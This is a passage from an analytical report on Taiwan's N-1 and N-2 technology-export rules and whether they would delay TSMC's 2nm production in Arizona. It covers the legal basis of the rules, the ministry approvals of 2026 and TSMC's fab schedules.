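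Lawyers have worried more about how much the amendment leaves undefined. Tien, Lin and Chen, in *Amendments to the Statute for Industrial Innovation*, advise companies to watch for the regulations that will define the countries, industries, technologies and amounts. Lee warns that discretionary review may turn companies, especially chipmakers, into instruments of state policy. The amendment's stated purpose was to stop critical technologies from leaving and weakening Taiwanese industry, but Lee found that the legislative documents also give the example of a company that maliciously closes factories and moves its capital abroad at its workers' expense. A test that covers both cases is too broad to help TSMC much in predicting a decision about 2nm.

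Leaving the criteria broad has some merit. A SemiWiki forum member replying to Nenni's post asked whether the government would enforce N-1 by node names, which TSMC could work around. A ministry with discretion can look at what a process does, how much capacity is moving and whether research is moving with it. But legislators who want a guarantee have to rely on whoever is minister.

The Global Taiwan Institute makes a more basic objection, that Taiwan's investment controls aim mainly to preserve industrial competitiveness when they should keep sensitive technology away from hostile governments. By that standard, a 2nm fab in Arizona is a much smaller concern than an older fab in China, but the amendment leaves investment in China to separate laws.

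Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, took a similar view of China in a March 2025 report on Taiwanese companies accused of helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei. It said Taiwan should apply stricter technology controls to China than to other countries. That is hard to reconcile with Liu Chin-ching's promise, nine days earlier, to apply N-1 equally.

### The list of core technologies

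Officials sometimes also cite the government's list of national core technologies. The first version, announced in December 2023, had 22 entries. One covers methods of making chips with processes below 14nm, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. That includes 2nm chips, but also the 4nm chips that TSMC makes in Arizona, so the list cannot be a ban on making such chips abroad.

The list is based on the National Security Act, which Taiwan amended in 2022 to punish people who steal trade secrets in these fields for foreign or hostile forces. According to the Control Yuan, other laws and procedures still govern investment, factories abroad, exports and technical cooperation. When the list came out, then economics minister Wang Mei-hua said it would not affect chipmakers' existing investments in China, Chuang and Lin reported in *Taiwan chip foundries' existing China investment not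 affected*. A TSMC engineer who secretly sold 2nm methods to a foreign company could face prosecution under the Act, but TSMC could take the same methods to Arizona with the ministry's approval.

This division of labour has critics too. The Control Yuan found rules on sensitive technology scattered across laws on national security, trade secrets, exports and investment. One expert it consulted wanted a separate export control law, and said the existing controls covered only technology connected with goods, leaving out pure know-how and important data. This gap matters because much of the value in chipmaking is in knowing how to run the process.

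The same expert explained why such a law would be hard to pass. Taiwan had twice tried to pass a law on sensitive technology, and both attempts failed after industry objected that the drafts were too broad. Companies that depend on the Chinese market feared for their business, while those competing with Chinese rivals wanted stronger protection. The expert also wanted the economics ministry to stop making decisions about economic security. Kuo's answers often showed a conflict between the ministry's duties to promote companies and to restrain them.

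### N-2, and the approvals of 2026

On 18 December 2025, Lin Fa-cheng (also written Faa-Jeng Lin), a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, told a parliamentary committee that the government followed a stricter standard for technology exports, the two-generation rule known as N-2. TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025) reports that Lin was answering Liu Shu-pin of the opposition Taiwan People's Party at a hearing mainly about the space industry.

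Lin's statement has little legal weight. The council compiles the list of core technologies, but the economics ministry decides on investments, and Article 22 mentions neither N-1 nor N-2. At the same hearing, Tsou Yu-hsin, an official from the ministry's industrial development agency, described the process differently, saying that the ministry reviewed TSMC's American investment for its effects on industry and national security, and that processes below 14nm needed strict control of equipment and materials. TVBS News does not report Tsou endorsing a two-generation rule.

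The ministry soon had a chance to show which standard it used. On 31 March 2026 it approved TSMC's application to use its 3nm process at the second Kumamoto fab, which is due to open in 2028 with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. The ministry had approved the fab in June 2024 for much older processes, 6nm to 12nm (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, had told Japan's prime minister in February that the change was due to demand for AI.

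On the day of the approval, TSMC's newest process in volume production was 2nm, so 3nm was one generation behind, which is enough for N-1 but not for N-2. A16 is due later in 2026, so 3nm should be two generations behind by the time the Japanese fab opens. The approval is compatible with N-2 only if the ministry measures the gap when production abroad starts. Tseng and Shih do not report the ministry citing either rule.

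The decision also suggests that the ministry approves the manufacturing process as well as the investment. TSMC already had permission to invest US$5.26 billion in the Kumamoto fab, but applied again for permission to make more advanced chips there. If the same practice applies to Arizona, the ministry could still review a move to a newer node at a fab whose funding it has already approved.

On 2 July 2026 the ministry approved a US$20 billion investment by TSMC in its American subsidiary, the largest such approval known. *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) reported that the money would pay for a fab and an advanced packaging plant, which assembles finished chips into larger units. It was the sixth TSMC investment in the United States to be approved, and it brought the total to US$44 billion, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in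 Arizona unit* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). TSMC had pledged US$165 billion by March 2025, so the ministry had cleared little more than a quarter of that sum. If TSMC keeps investing in instalments of this size, it will need several more approvals.

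## When does TSMC plan to make 2nm chips in Arizona, and would the rule delay it?

TSMC plans to make 2nm chips in volume at its third Arizona fab by the end of the decade. Under most readings of the N-1 rule, TSMC will have a new enough process running in Taiwan by then, so the rule would cause little or no delay. The strictest reading of N-2 would delay 2nm production in Arizona by a year or more, but it would also forbid 3nm production there, for which TSMC is already installing equipment.

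### The plan for Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a US$12 billion project. By April 2024 it planned to spend US$65 billion on three fabs. The US$100 billion that Wei and Trump announced in March 2025 was for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

Wei announced another US$100 billion on 16 July 2026, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It would pay for more packaging plants and for fabs making chips at "2-nanometer and below", probably four or more buildings in total. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* puts the total investment at US$265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging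 plants. Trump put it at US$365 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, but TSMC told Reuters that the total had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

The three fabs in the 2024 plan now look like this:

| Fab | Plan in April 2024 | Process, late 2026 | Equipment | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm, first half of 2025 | 4nm | From December 2022 | Since late 2024 |
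| Second | 3nm and 2nm, 2028 | 3nm | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2nm or newer, by 2030 | 2nm and A16 | September 2027 | By the end of the decade |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for the second and third fabs. The 2027 production date comes from Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. On that call, Wei said the second fab was finished, workers were installing its equipment, and it would start slightly earlier than planned.

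TSMC has brought forward its plans for 3nm chips in Arizona but delayed those for 2nm. In 2024 it expected to make its first American 2nm chips in 2028, at the second fab. It now expects to make them at the third fab, possibly two years later. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that Wei brought the second fab forward because American customers had urged TSMC to hurry. In October 2025 Wei also spoke of upgrading Arizona "faster to N2" because of demand for AI chips, according to TrendForce. But before he said this, the public target for the third fab was already the end of the decade, and it was the same in December 2026.

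The equipment date suggests that production could start earlier. Once the tools are in a fab, qualifying the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), and the second fab's schedule allows about that long. If the third fab gets its tools in September 2027 and goes as smoothly, it could be making 2nm chips by autumn 2028. TSMC has not promised this, but it is a reasonable earliest date, and 2030 is the latest that fits the official target.

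TSMC began early work on a fourth fab in spring 2026 and broke ground on a fifth on 4 December. It now lists A14, its 1.4nm process, among those it will eventually use in Phoenix, but gives no date. A year earlier, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by TrendForce, Arizona was expected to stop at 1.6nm, with 1.4nm production staying centred in Taiwan. TSMC is also considering production in Texas, where it may work with Elon Musk's Terafab chip project, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei said in October that TSMC would have to operate any such fab itself.

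### What Taiwan will be making by then

TSMC has made 2nm chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2025. They brought in 3 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third. Wei expects capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027.

A16 should come next. In October 2025, TSMC scheduled it for the second half of 2026, together with N2P, an improved version of N2, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A year later, Wei's prepared remarks covered N2 and A14 but not A16, and it is unclear whether volume production of A16 has started.

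TSMC plans to begin risk production (early runs before the process is fully proven) of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Two variants, A13 and A12, are due in 2029.

### Is A16 a new generation?

When the N-1 rule would allow 2nm production abroad depends on whether A16 counts as the next generation, and no Taiwanese law defines a chip generation.

TSMC's descriptions suggest that A16 isn't a separate generation. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the April 2026 call, lists N2P and A16 as enhancements within the 2nm family. In July, Wei called A14 "another full-node stride from N2", skipping A16, and described A13 and A12 as extensions of A14. By this count, the generations are 3nm, 2nm (including A16) and A14 (including A13 and A12).

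A16 could be counted separately from 2nm because it has its own number and a real change in design, which moves the wiring that supplies power to the back of the chip. But a new name can't be enough by itself, or N2P would count too. TSMC tells investors that A16 belongs to the 2nm family, but if the ministry enforced N-1, the company would benefit from arguing that A16 was new.

The two ways of counting and the two versions of the rule give four results for 2nm:

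| Rule | Is A16 a new generation? | What Taiwan must make first | Earliest date for 2nm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | Yes | A16 | Second half of 2026, if on schedule |
| N-1 | No | A14 | 2028 |
| N-2 | Yes | A16 and A14 | 2028 |
| N-2 | No | A14 and the family after it | Around 2031 |

The 2031 date is an estimate, because TSMC has not scheduled the process family after A14. TSMC started 3nm production in 2022 and 2nm in late 2025, and it plans to start A14 in 2028, so new families are roughly three years apart.

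On the first reading, the rule would not delay Arizona unless Taiwan started A16 about two years late. On the two readings that give 2028, a delay depends on the exact start dates. If Arizona keeps to the official target and starts in 2029 or 2030, A14 will already be in production. If Arizona is ready in September 2028 and A14 starts that December, TSMC would have to wait three months. The three-year waiting period that Taiwanese media reported in 2024 would have much the same effect, since it would end for 2nm in the last quarter of 2028.

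Only the last reading causes a serious delay, of about one to three years. It is also hard to reconcile with what the government has accepted. If A16 belongs to the 2nm family, 3nm will be only one generation behind Taiwan's best when the second Arizona fab opens in 2027. That satisfies N-1, but N-2 would require TSMC to wait for A14. Yet the ministry approved money for that fab in 2024. The first Arizona fab also satisfied N-1 but would have failed N-2, because when it began making 4nm chips in late 2024, TSMC's newest process in volume production was 3nm.

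These dates assume that the ministry measures the gap when production abroad begins. If it measured the gap when it approved the process, N-1 could restrict TSMC sooner. TSMC would presumably want approval for 2nm before it installed equipment in September 2027. A16 should be running by then, but A14 will not be. If the ministry counted A16 as part of the 2nm family, it could therefore refuse, and the third fab would have to wait until 2028 for its tools. When the ministry approved 3nm for Kumamoto, 2nm was already in production in Taiwan, so that approval doesn't settle which date counts.

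### Lin's example

Lin Fa-cheng, the deputy science minister, illustrated N-2 by saying that 1.6nm technology could leave Taiwan once TSMC had developed 1.4nm or 1.2nm. The example doesn't quite match the rule. If each number counts as a generation, 1.6nm is two generations behind 1.2nm but only one behind 1.4nm, which would be N-1. If each TSMC family counts as a generation, 1.4nm and 1.2nm belong to the same generation, and 1.6nm is only one behind both.

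"Developed" is also a looser condition than "in volume production". TSMC could reasonably say it had developed A14 when risk production began in 2027. Even if Lin meant volume production of A12, the date would be 2029, which is compatible with TSMC's target of making A16 in Arizona by the end of the decade. 2nm is older than A16, so it could be made abroad at least as early. If officials apply N-2 as Lin's example suggests, the rule would probably not disrupt the plan for the third fab.

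### Why Arizona would be behind anyway

TSMC's Arizona production has lagged Taiwan's by much more than N-1 requires. Arizona began making 4nm chips about four years after TSMC started the related 5nm process in Taiwan, and the gap for 3nm will be nearly five years. N-1 would have allowed TSMC to make 3nm chips in Arizona from late 2025, when 2nm production began in Taiwan, but TSMC will not start until the third quarter of 2027. Something other than the rule must explain the delay after late 2025.

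This is partly because TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan. Wei said in July that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and increasing output takes five to seven years. The engineers who developed a process need to be nearby to fix problems on the first production lines. Even if these problems last two years, the upper end of Chen Chien-pang's estimate, they should be over for 2nm by the end of 2027, so they can't explain a wait until 2030.

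Construction and staffing take longer. TSMC broke ground on the third Arizona fab in spring 2025, so the building work will have taken almost two and a half years by the time the main equipment arrives. *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, cites an industry source who said a fab in Kaohsiung went from announcement to volume production in two years. The source was praising the government's help and may have picked a favorable case, but the difference is large.

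The first Arizona fab took about two years to go from its first equipment to volume production. At the ceremony for that equipment in December 2022, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recalled that the company's earlier attempt to manufacture in America had run into problems with costs, people and culture, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). These problems seem to be easing. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the share of usable chips from the first fab is now comparable to that in Taiwan. TSMC expects the second fab to take only about a year from equipment to production. If experience keeps shortening the lag, N-1 could constrain later processes, though it hardly matters for 2nm.

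The rule is most likely to delay A14. If the fifth fab follows the third fab's timetable, with about two and a half years of building and a year of setting up, it could start production around the middle of 2030. TSMC has not said it will make A14 at that fab or start it there that year. If it did, and officials counted each family of nodes as one generation, N-1 would require A14's successor to be running in Taiwan first, perhaps in 2031. If they counted A12 as a new generation, there would be no wait.

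Making chips in Arizona is also expensive. TSMC told investors in October that new fabs overseas would take nearly two percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, and three to four points in the following years as more American fabs start up. It can afford this with a gross margin of 66 per cent, but it has little reason to expand there faster than its customers will pay for.

Customers give TSMC reasons both to make 2nm chips in Arizona sooner and to expand production in Taiwan. They persuaded TSMC to speed up 3nm in Arizona, and AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2nm process there, GeekRadar reports. But AMD is already shipping that generation, so Arizona will be an additional source of supply. Customers also have to test their designs on each new production line before relying on that line. With demand far above supply, TSMC's quickest way to deliver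 more 2nm chips is to expand the lines already working in Taiwan.

Electricity supply could eventually make Arizona more attractive to TSMC. Wei said in January 2026 that he was worried about whether Taiwan's power supply would keep up with the company's expansion. The economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry, citing its projections for 2032, but Focus Taiwan noted that the ministry gave no supporting figures.

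### What Washington has asked for

The American government has pressed mostly for more chip production in America. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted America to make half the chips it needs. Days later Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who was leading the trade talks, said Taiwan had never agreed to such a split and would not.

The United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in January 2026. Shortly before, the New York Times had reported that TSMC would commit to at least five more fabs in Arizona as part of talks on cutting the US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. Under the deal, Taiwanese companies would invest US$250 billion in the United States, and another US$250 billion would help move the rest of the chip supply chain there.

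The Department of Commerce attributes TSMC's extra US$100 billion in July to that deal, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. Both probably contributed. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that Wei said in October 2025, three months before the deal, that TSMC was close to buying a second large plot in Arizona. That supports his account, although the tariff talks were already under way.

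In the summer of 2026, Trump again said that America's share of the chip market would reach 50 per cent, and that TSMC would double its building programme in Arizona. Kung Ming-hsin, who had succeeded Kuo as economics minister, replied on 2 July that TSMC had 16 fabs and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that it could not reach that number in America however much it built there, according to CNA's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Two weeks later TSMC raised the number it planned in America to 12. Kung is probably right about total capacity, because Taiwan also has its older fabs, but the gap in new plants is smaller than he suggested.

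The cabinet responded to the July announcement by promising to keep the largest capacity and the most advanced technology in Taiwan, CNA reported. The N-1 rule helps only with the second promise, because TSMC could keep every American fab a generation behind and still make half of America's chips there.
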